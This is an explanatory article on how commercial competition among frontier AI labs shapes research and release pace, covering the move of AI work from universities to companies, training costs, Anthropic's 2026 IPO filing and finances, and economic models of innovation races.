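# How commercial competition affects AI progress and the pace of model releases

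## Who builds frontier AI, and how did the work move into companies?

Commercial competition in artificial intelligence is the rivalry among the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They compete for customers, investment and a fairly small pool of researchers. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at the time, and the companies that train them are commonly called frontier labs. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Fifteen years ago the leading work came largely from universities, and governments paid for much of it. The move into companies raises two questions that people often confuse: whether competition makes AI more capable faster, and whether it makes companies release new models to the public sooner. The answers can differ because a lab can hold a finished model for months before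 releasing it.

### How a frontier model is made

Developers first pretrain a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, by having it repeatedly predict the next fragment of a text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions. Leading models train on tens of trillions of these fragments, called tokens, in runs that can last more than 100 days, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data on the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further, first on worked examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens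 the behavior that led to success.

The usual measure of such a project's size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The research institute Epoch AI, whose database *Data on AI Models* is the source of many of the counts in this field, defines a frontier model as one that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI gives the same figure in its list of the largest models up to mid-2025. It estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 4.6 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok-3, released two years later, which is about 22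 times as many.

When training ends, only the lab has the model. The lab often uses it first for its own programming and research, which is called internal deployment, and some models are only ever used this way. Release means making a model available to people outside the lab, either to everyone or to selected customers. The most common way is to keep the model on servers the lab controls, where the lab can still change or withdraw it, and give customers' software access over the internet. According to Stanford HAI, 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released this way. The alternative is to release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but the lab cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

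### From university laboratories to companies

From the 1960s on, the US Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, funded the early AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Companies took part too (IBM built the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997), but universities trained the people and published most of the methods. A handful of academic groups, some funded by Canadian public grants, kept working on neural networks during the long period when they were out of fashion.

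AI research began to move into companies after a University of Toronto team won the 2012 ImageNet contest, a yearly competition in sorting photographs into a thousand categories. Geoffrey Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network called AlexNet, which beat the runner-up by more than ten percentage points. At that time, a professor and two students could produce the best result in the world by training a network for about a week on two consumer graphics cards. Google bought the small company the three had formed in March 2013, and in January 2014 it bought DeepMind, a London start-up that aimed to build general-purpose AI.

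OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, partly as a counterweight to Google. Its founders wrote that it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company, which the non-profit controlled and which could pay investors a return up to a fixed limit. OpenAI said the change would allow it "to rapidly increase our investments in compute and talent". Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In October 2025 OpenAI removed the limit and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, an ordinary for-profit company in most respects, except that its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The original non-profit kept control of the board and took about a quarter of the shares.

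Anthropic was a company from the start. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded it in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, with AI safety as its declared purpose. OpenAI's history is better evidence of why the work moved into companies, because OpenAI first tried to pursue the same stated aim without investors and said it stopped because of the cost of chips and staff. Founders have an interest in giving that explanation, but outside estimates of training costs support it.

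### How far the balance has tipped

Stanford HAI, using Epoch's database, counts 95 notable AI models for 2025. Companies made 87 of them, or 91.6%. Universities made one on their own and five with companies. OpenAI accounts for 19, Google for 12 and Alibaba for 11.

Some of the imbalance in that share comes from how Epoch AI chooses notable models. A model qualifies if it advanced the state of the art, drew many citations, had over a million monthly users, mattered historically or cost more than a million dollars to develop. The user and cost tests are much easier to pass with a company's customers and budget. The sector labels probably hide some academic work as well. Epoch counts a model as a collaboration only when at least 30% of the authors come from each sector, according to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, so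 a company paper with a couple of university co-authors would be counted as industry.

Counting models by training compute avoids most of these problems. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. All of them came from companies rather than universities, though one of the companies, Saudi Aramco, is mostly state-owned.

The move into companies was well under way before ChatGPT. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured it in a paper in the journal *Science*, which MIT Sloan summarised in 2023. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. In image recognition, the average company model in 2021 had 29 times as many parameters as the average academic one. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Authorship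 changed much less, with the share of papers at leading AI conferences that had at least one company co-author rising from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020, so most papers still had no company author.

The share of graduates going to companies has fallen a little since then. Of the new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2024, 62.75% went to companies and 31.59% to academia, according to Stanford HAI. The share fell because academic employers hired more of them, up from 79 in 2022 to 145 in 2024, while the number hired by companies rose only from 280 to 288.

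Ownership of the hardware shifted to companies later and faster. Governments and universities held about 60% of the world's AI supercomputing performance in 2019 and about 15% in 2025, while the companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80%, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The dataset covers only 10–20% of such systems, but the figures probably understate the companies' share, because governments publish details of their machines far more readily than companies do, so the missing systems are mostly private. Government and university researchers can also rent time on company machines, so they have access to more computing power than the ownership figures suggest. The largest known public system in March 2025, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of the performance of the largest known private one, xAI's Colossus.

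### What it costs to take part

The work moved into companies mainly because of money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of a training run by dividing its training compute by the number of operations a chip performs in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly rent. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. If it runs at 35% of that rate in practice, the top of their range for pretraining, Llama 3.1 needs about 30 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the run costs about $60 million.

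Newer frontier models cost more. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost $490 million to train. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Epoch AI projected from this trend that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A later estimate of the growth is somewhat lower. In *The price of the frontier*, the writer Dror Poleg charts Epoch's estimates up to July 2026 and finds roughly a tenfold rise since GPT-4, or about a doubling each year. It is hard to know how much this difference means, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts or training times of several of their largest models. Outsiders can't estimate the cost of every run, so such charts may leave out the most expensive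 ones.

The run that produces the finished model accounts for only a small part of a lab's spending on research computing. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which some $500 million went on the final runs of models that it released. The rest paid for smaller trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. Final runs took 12.3% of research computing at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market filings gave the totals. These are rough estimates for only three companies, but in each case the final runs took less than a quarter of the total. A university that found $60 million for a single run would therefore still lack the experiments that labs use to decide how to set the run up.

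Public research money comes in much smaller amounts. The US National Science Foundation's AI institutes, among the larger grants available to academic AI groups, have received about $20 million each over five years. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson put the combined AI budget of non-defence US agencies at $1.5 billion for 2021, and the European Commission's planned AI spending for the same year at €1 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone in 2019. Training Grok 4 would have used a third of the US agencies' 2021 AI budget. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

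Governments could once afford the biggest machines. In 2019 the leading systems included Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the hardware in Colossus cost $7 billion, 35 times as much. Between 2019 and 2025 the performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and that of the leading public ones 1.9-fold, a difference that compounds to a factor of about eight over six years. Part of the explanation is that companies' bigger machines produced better models, which attracted users and investment that paid for still bigger machines. This cycle can continue as long as investors believe in commercial AI. A national laboratory gets no such return on a good model and has to ask its legislature to fund the next machine.

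Staff made up 29–49% of the development cost of the frontier models that Epoch AI studied, compared with 47–67% for hardware and 2–6% for energy. Universities can match neither the salaries nor the machines that companies offer. Academics who stayed at universities also had trouble getting chips. On Canada's national research computing platform, demand for graphics processors rose 25-fold after 2013, and in the years before 2023 the platform could meet only about a fifth of that demand.

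Brookings also lists data among the companies' advantages. Data is likely the weakest part of the explanation for the original shift, because much of the text for pretraining came from the open web, where universities could collect it too. It may matter more now that companies pay for private material. Amazon, for example, signed a licence with the *New York Times* in May 2025 to train on its articles.

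### What universities and public programmes still do

Several governments have tried to bring researchers back into the field by giving them computing power. The United States opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, which gives academics time on public and donated machines. The European Union has gone further. Its "AI factories" offer computing power to researchers, start-ups and smaller firms, and it plans five "gigafactories" for training frontier models, each with the equivalent of at least 100,000 H100 chips. According to interface, a European think tank, a fund of €20 billion is to cover only about a third of the capital cost of each site.

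At their minimum size, the five gigafactories would together hold half a million H100 equivalents. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, after growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The whole European programme would have been about 3% of that total, and its share shrinks with each year of construction. That might well be enough to train one competitive model, but it would not shift the balance between public and private ownership by much.

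Universities still train nearly all of the people the labs hire, and they still help build some large models. Tsinghua University in Beijing contributed to four of the notable models of 2025. Some non-profits also build models from scratch. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle publishes the training data and code of its Olmo language models along with the parameters, which hardly any company does. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 came without their training code and only four had fully open-source code. Stanford HAI cites one of the institute's models, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, as evidence that carefully selecting data can make up for size, since it has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 and "comparable" results on several benchmarks. "Comparable" is generous, since Stanford HAI's own chart shows Olmo 3 at 78.1% and Grok 4 at 92.7% on the 2025 edition of a mathematics competition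 for American high-school students.

Academics also test what the companies build. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, then at MIT, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, documented racial and gender bias in commercial face-recognition systems. They didn't need inside access, because they could feed the systems photographs and count the errors. Researchers can test a released frontier model in much the same way, but they need the lab to give them access to a model it has deployed only internally.

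## What does a company gain from having the best model?

An academic who makes a breakthrough in AI gets credit for being first. Other researchers cite the paper, and citations bring jobs, grants and prizes. The credit lasts even after someone else does better. Researchers still cite the AlexNet paper, although many later networks classify photographs far more accurately. Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks he began in the 1980s.

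A public agency that funds an AI program to solve a problem benefits if the program solves it, even if a competitor's program is better. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US military planned transport with DART, a scheduling program that DARPA had funded. DARPA later claimed that DART alone had repaid thirty years of the agency's spending on AI research.

The company with the best model gains revenue, capital and recruits, but it can lose them within months if a competitor releases a better one. The most detailed evidence on how this works comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public for the first time. US law requires such a document to set out the company's finances and main risks. The risk warnings, which take up 94 of the 335 pages, are weaker evidence than the accounts because companies include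 them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

### How a better model brings in revenue

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, then reached $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Most of it comes from businesses that pay for each token a model processes, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Anthropic expects such revenue to remain "the substantial majority" of its total, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports.

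Pay-per-use pricing lets a company's revenue grow very quickly when customers like a new model. For every $100 a group of customers spent in one year on Claude, Anthropic's family of models, the same group was spending about $900 a year later, even after accounting for those who cut back or left, according to a calculation from the company's IPO filing in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Revenue can also fall quickly under this pricing, because many customers have no long-term contract and can reduce or cancel their spending at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*. Five customers, whom Anthropic did not name, supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $8.3 billion. They spent an average of $1.7 billion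 each, so one customer's decision could noticeably affect Anthropic's results.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced and capable models, and that failing to do so could harm its business. The company also warned that an expensive training run can fail.

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, an account of the company's filing in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. The figure shows that Anthropic's customers adopt new models quickly, but it can't show how many would have gone to a competitor if Anthropic had released nothing. Rapid growth alone could produce a high percentage. Anthropic took in $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the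 third. If customers had kept spending $4.7 billion a quarter on the old models and used the new ones only for additional work, the new models would still have brought in 72% of third-quarter revenue. Customers also tend to move to the newest version when it costs about the same, whether or not they would have left without it.

A period when a company falls behind is a better test, and Anthropic may have had one in the summer of 2026. Its revenue grew by about 145% from the first quarter to the second, then by 47% from the second to the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes the slowdown to customers disliking three successive versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He expected growth to recover with Opus 5.5, released in late September. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) suggests that demand for Anthropic's products, including its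 programming tool Claude Code, may instead be close to saturation.

OpenAI's fivefold price cut in July and a possible summer dip in business use could also explain the slowdown. Saturation seems less likely, because Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing power in the third quarter, which turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A company with too few customers would be unlikely to do that, unless it wanted the chips for training. Weaker models probably explain some of the slowdown, but one quarter isn't enough to tell how much, and revenue still grew by nearly half.

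Over longer periods, customers have moved toward better models. OpenAI had 50% of the enterprise market by usage in 2023, but by 2025 it had 25% and Anthropic had 32%. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) attributes this change to the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7. The figures match a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, so the exact shares deserve some caution. Anthropic's share was highest in programming, at 42%. Businesses can also most easily tell a good model from a mediocre one in programming, because they can check whether the code runs.

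A lab also gets to use its own best model. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). In thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic's central business plan is to have its models do more and more of the work of building their successors, and the company believes it will otherwise lose to its rivals. If he is right, a lead in capability is worth more than the sales it brings, because it also speeds up work on the next model. The share of code a model writes is a poor measure of that speedup, since people may still make the decisions that determine how good the next model is.

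### Bills that come due whatever the sales

Anthropic has to reserve much of its computing power years before it knows how much its customers will use. By 10 November 2026 it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion comes due in the year to September 2027. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic would take in $67.8 billion in a year, which would not quite cover those payments.

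Anthropic is committed to spending less than the headline total. Muppidi and Hirsch counted contracts worth up to $807 billion in the original filing, but some depend on suppliers delivering the capacity, and Anthropic can cancel others. The largest example is its agreements with SpaceX, which owns the rival lab xAI. According to the filing, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. But from 2027 it can leave the deal by giving 90 days' notice and paying about $9 billion more.

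The cloud contracts are much harder to escape. Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion "regardless of actual usage", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report on the draft prospectus that thezvi reproduces. Yeni Şafak puts the total of such commitments since late 2025 at $417 billion or more, which is nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of the first half of 2026. The comparison is slightly unfair because Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third, but it shows that the contracts make sense only if revenue keeps growing. Understanding AI estimates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recover the money.

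A company with fixed contracts for chips has a strong reason to keep them busy, and a better model is one way to do that. If Anthropic could rent chips by the day, it could return them when customers left for a competitor's better model, and its costs would fall along with its sales. Under fixed contracts, its sales fall but its costs stay the same. When Anthropic has already paid for the capacity, most of what an additional customer pays is gain.

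Anthropic could also fill its machines by lowering prices, and it cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. But fixed contracts favor research in another way, because chips that customers aren't using can run experiments at little additional cost. A fall in sales could therefore leave a lab with more computing power for research than it had planned, at least until it runs out of money.

Anthropic is far from that point. It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its computing and infrastructure costs fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express. The pressure comes from the later years of the contracts, many of which run well into the 2030s.

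Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and Google has committed up to $40 billion. Both also sell Claude to their own cloud customers. These deals helped Anthropic get computing power that it could not have paid for out of revenue, and they give Amazon and Google several reasons to want Claude to keep improving. But if AI earned less than expected, these suppliers could lose the value of their Anthropic shares and their largest orders at the same time.

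### Investors and the stock market

Two days before its shares began trading in November, Anthropic was still offering 825 million of them at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). On 18 November it raised the price to $83 and the number of shares to about 980 million. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About $79.4 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders.

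Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The company raised a further $26 billion in a private sale to business partners, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares promised to employees and others, according to The Tech Portal (2026) in *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*.

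Together with its existing cash, these sales give Anthropic nearly $240 billion before fees, about a quarter of its total commitments. The rest will have to come from customers, lenders or further share sales.

Investors' opinion of Anthropic can change quickly. In October, some current and prospective investors lowered their estimate of its value from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within about a week, after the company disclosed financial details at an investor event, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). AI shares were falling around the world at the time, so Anthropic's results were not the only cause. The $500 billion drop was about fifteen times the revenue the company had earned that year. A company with a lower valuation must sell a larger stake for each dollar it raises, which matters a great deal to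 Anthropic because it will probably have to raise money again.

A listing often gives shareholders the power to replace managers who disappoint them, but Anthropic's shareholders will have very little of this power. The seven co-founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects most of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its stated purpose is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Dario Amodei said on the day of the listing that the company would not give in to business pressure. Its governance makes it hard for shareholders to remove him, but the company still needs money, and investors who have no votes can still refuse to buy the next batch of shares.

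The share price also shows competitors' progress from day to day. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released its R1 model in January 2025 and said it had trained the underlying model for a few million dollars. A week later, Nvidia lost 17% of its value, almost $600 billion, in one day. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies then, so investors who thought R1 was bad news for American AI could only sell shares in related public companies. Some of that fall reflected a fear that labs would need fewer chips, which has little to do with who has the best model, and Nvidia recovered within months. The next such surprise will also affect Anthropic's share price and the savings of many of its employees.

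Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to list its shares so that it can see how investors receive Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called going public in 2026 "ill-advised". Meanwhile, its competitors are raising money. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June, and additional shares later brought the total to $85.7 billion. Meta was seeking up to $95 billion in October. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned in June that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting", partly because Google had announced plans to raise $80 billion.

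Large fundraising rounds make it harder for rival labs to stop competing. When one lab raises tens of billions of dollars for chips, its rivals can expect it to train a stronger model in a year or two, and they need money of their own to keep up. Anthropic told investors that it competes for computing power with companies that have far greater resources, and that it may be unable to train competitive models if it can't get enough. Google and Meta can also pay for AI with advertising revenue, which gives them an advantage over Anthropic, which gets substantially all of its revenue from AI.

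### Competition for researchers

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee over the previous twelve months. It spent roughly $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of the year. A researcher who found a way to do the same work with 1% less computing power would have saved the company about $190 million over that period. Very large pay packages can therefore be reasonable business decisions if the company can tell in advance which researchers will make such discoveries.

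Meta made the best-known offers. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. That month, Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. He had an interest in making a competitor look desperate, and a Meta executive replied that only a few senior people got offers of that size. That summer, the *New York Times* reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had accepted about $250 million over four years. Newspapers report the extremes, so these packages are a poor guide to ordinary pay at the labs.

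Meta made these offers a few months after its Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers. That fits the idea that a lab with weaker models has to pay researchers more, while a leading lab can pay them less because they want to work on the best systems. But Meta also made the offers because it was building a new group from scratch and had enough money to do so quickly.

Success also makes it cheaper to pay people in shares. If a company's valuation doubles, it can offer a new researcher a package of the same value with half as many shares. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, while most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days before they can sell everything. Employees who hold the rest of their shares through that period have a stake in the next model's success, and competitors' offers will look better to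 them if the shares fall.

### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model. Half of the leads on the index have lasted about seven weeks or less. A lead may be very small, and many customers would not notice a difference of one or two points. The index also measures general capability, so a model can lose first place and still be the best for programming or medical questions. PitchBook (2026), which sells research to investors, estimates that leads on individual benchmarks have a half-life of six to twelve months. The two estimates may both be right, since a company can stay ahead on a particular test long after it has lost the overall lead.

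At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns about $1.3 billion a week, or $9 billion over seven weeks. If having the top model raised sales by 10% for that time, a seven-week lead would bring in roughly $900 million. That is nearly twice what Epoch AI estimates xAI spent on training Grok 4, but final training runs took less than a quarter of research computing at the three companies that Denain and Wu examined. On those proportions, a model like Grok 4 would need about $2 billion of research computing in all, and a brief lead would not pay for it. The 10% is only an assumption, and a lead might win customers who stay for years. But if it is anywhere near right, most of the return on a new model comes from remaining good enough to keep customers over many months, and fairly little comes from being first.

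Free open-weight models also limit what a leader can charge, because hosting firms compete to offer them cheaply. These models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to Epoch AI research that Yeni Şafak cites, so a lab can expect to have about that long before customers can get similar capability from many suppliers. The delay may be longer in practice, because developers often tune models for popular benchmarks, and a model that matches another's scores can still be worse at long, messy tasks.

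Prices fall quickly as a result. Morningstar, an investment research firm, found that the price of processing text with AI fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and the autumn of 2026, from $17 to 50 cents. Some of that decline may come from customers moving to smaller, cheaper models. In March 2025 Epoch AI avoided this problem by measuring the price of reaching a fixed score on each of several benchmarks. That price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50. At that rate, a task that cost $100 with one year's best model would cost $2 a year later.

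A lab that stopped improving its models would therefore have to keep cutting prices to keep its customers, while still paying the same amount for chips. It could try to make up the difference by selling far more, as the market as a whole has done so far. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, says that even a further 90% price cut would not reduce total spending on AI if usage kept growing as it has. A single lab can more dependably keep its prices up by selling something that cheap models can't yet do. Even if Anthropic never lost a customer to OpenAI, it would need new models because its existing ones keep losing value.

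### Customers who stay, and customers who choose something cheaper

There is good evidence that customers pay for more than capability. In an assessment published in the second quarter of 2026, PitchBook argues that Anthropic's real protection against competitors is Claude Code, which then had 54% of the enterprise market for AI programming tools. Companies have built the tool into their systems for testing and releasing software and their procedures for complying with regulations. Switching would mean rebuilding and rechecking all of this, so a company might well keep Claude even if a competitor's model were slightly better.

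Even without a long-term contract, a customer may find that switching costs more than it gains. Anthropic appears to be making it more expensive to leave. Among customers who spent at least $100,000 over a year, the share using both its developer platform and at least one of its applications rose from about 30% at the end of 2025 to more than 50% in the third quarter of 2026. Switching costs would also explain why Anthropic's revenue kept growing through the summer, when its models were supposedly worse than OpenAI's.

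PitchBook acknowledges that Anthropic's heavy dependence on one kind of work weakens this position. Switching costs may also protect a lab less as models improve, because programming models can increasingly rewrite software to work with a different supplier.

Among consumers, habit and distribution seem to matter even more. OpenAI was losing its lead among businesses in 2025, but people were still sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion prompts a day. Most of them probably never compared its benchmark scores with Claude's. Google can offer Gemini through its search engine and Android phones, and Meta can offer its own models through WhatsApp and Instagram. These companies still need a good model, but they can win users without the best one.

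Some customers choose a weaker model because it is cheaper. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform for building and running web applications, open-weight models processed 13% of the text in April 2026 and more than half in August, even though the best models were still closed.

But the same platform also shows why labs keep trying to build the most capable model. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of what Vercel's customers spent on AI in August, even though open-weight models processed most of the text. Developers seem to send routine work to cheap models and pay much more for tasks those models can't do well. Vercel's customers are mostly software developers, who care more than most people about how well a model writes code, so this split in spending may be less sharp elsewhere. Axios expects no single company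 to take the whole market, partly because most large investors will spread their money across all the leading AI companies.

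## What does economic theory say competition does to the pace of research?

A lab with close rivals has to keep improving its models because the old ones lose value quickly. But rivals also take away much of what an improvement would earn, and they may spend money repeating each other's work, so competition doesn't necessarily make research faster overall. Economists have disagreed since the 1940s about which of these effects is larger, mostly with ordinary manufacturers in mind.

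### The firm that already has the market

The economist Joseph Schumpeter made the classic case for large firms in 1943. A company pays for research in advance and recovers the money only if it can charge more than its costs for a while afterwards. If rivals copy a discovery at once and push the price down to cost, companies earn nothing from making discoveries, so they don't pay for research. Schumpeter also thought competition left firms with too little money to do research. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) points out that this second argument assumes weak financial markets, since a firm with a good idea could otherwise borrow or sell shares. The argument fits AI rather badly, because Anthropic raised a large amount of money before it sold any shares to the public.

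Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that a monopolist gains less from a cost-saving invention than an outside inventor who can license it to a competitive industry. Suppose the monopolist earns $60 a year now and would earn $100 with the invention. It gains only $40, because the new profit replaces the $60 it was already earning. An inventor who starts with nothing and can collect the same $100 in royalties gains all of it. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the replacement effect.

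The outside inventor can collect the full 100 only if the invention cuts costs drastically. After a smaller improvement, the inventor can charge a royalty no higher than the saving on each unit, because otherwise firms would go back to the old method. Arrow proved that the inventor still gains more than the monopolist would, because a monopolist keeps its price up by selling less and so has fewer units on which to save. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a monopolist sells half as much as a competitive industry would, so a very small cost saving is worth about half as much to it as to the outside inventor.

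Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent in its market. Suppose a rival is working on the same invention and would cut the monopolist's profit from 60 to 10 if it got there first. The monopolist would then earn 100 instead of 10 by innovating, a gain of 90, which is more than twice the 40 it would gain without the rival.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that an established firm can even have a stronger incentive to invent than its challenger. Suppose the established firm would earn 100 if it got an invention first. If the rival got it first, the rival would earn 50 and the established firm only 10, because the two would earn less in total than the established firm could alone. The established firm would therefore pay up to 90 to get the invention first, and the rival only up to 50. Some British evidence fits this argument. Richard Blundell, Rachel Griffith and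 John Van Reenen found that an innovation raised a firm's stock-market value much more when the firm already had a large market share.

Whether a dominant firm does more research than an outsider therefore depends a good deal on how soon it expects someone else to make the discovery. It may also depend on the kind of discovery. Arrow studied cheaper ways of making an existing product, while a new AI model can often do things that the old one couldn't. *Product Innovation Incentives* examines a market in which the innovator sells a new product alongside an old one. There, a monopolist has a stronger incentive to innovate than a firm facing one rival if the new product is better than the old, and a weaker one if it isn't. The monopolist can set the prices of both products together, whereas a rival selling the old product would cut its price to keep customers.

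### Research as a race

In the late 1970s economists began to treat research as a race in which nobody knows when the winner will finish. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, imagined several identical firms pursuing one invention, with the whole prize going to the first to succeed. Each firm decides at the start how much to invest, and investing more raises its chance of success in any given month.

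In Loury's model of a research race, adding a firm makes each of the others invest less, because each now has a smaller chance of winning. The first success still tends to come sooner, since the extra firm's effort more than makes up for what the others cut. The firms together spend more than would be best for them as a group, because each ignores how its own spending reduces its rivals' chances of winning. If one lab makes a discovery a month before another would have, it takes the whole prize, but the world gets the discovery only a month sooner.

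The finding that each firm spends less when it has more rivals depends on when firms pay for research. In *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, Lee and Wilde (1980) model firms that spend month by month and stop as soon as one of them wins. Each firm then spends more as the number of rivals grows. With many rivals, the race will probably end soon, so a firm gains little by going slowly and counting on a chance to win later.

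Frontier labs' spending fits both versions in part. Anthropic has to commit to chips years ahead, which resembles the upfront payment in Loury's model, but it can move those chips to other research or to serving customers if a rival makes a discovery first. Which version fits better matters less for the pace of research than for the labs' finances, because in both, the first success comes sooner when more firms compete.

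### One lab against four

To see where the extra speed comes from, suppose one lab makes a certain breakthrough at a chance rate of 0.25 a year. This means that its chance of success in any short period is 0.25 times the length of the period in years. The lab then has about a 22% chance of success within the first year and an average wait of 1/0.25, or 4 years.

If three more labs join with the same budget and their chances of success are independent, the rates add up to 1 a year. The average wait for the first breakthrough falls to 1 year, and the chance of a breakthrough within the first year rises to about 63%. Together, the four labs spend four times as much per year as the one did.

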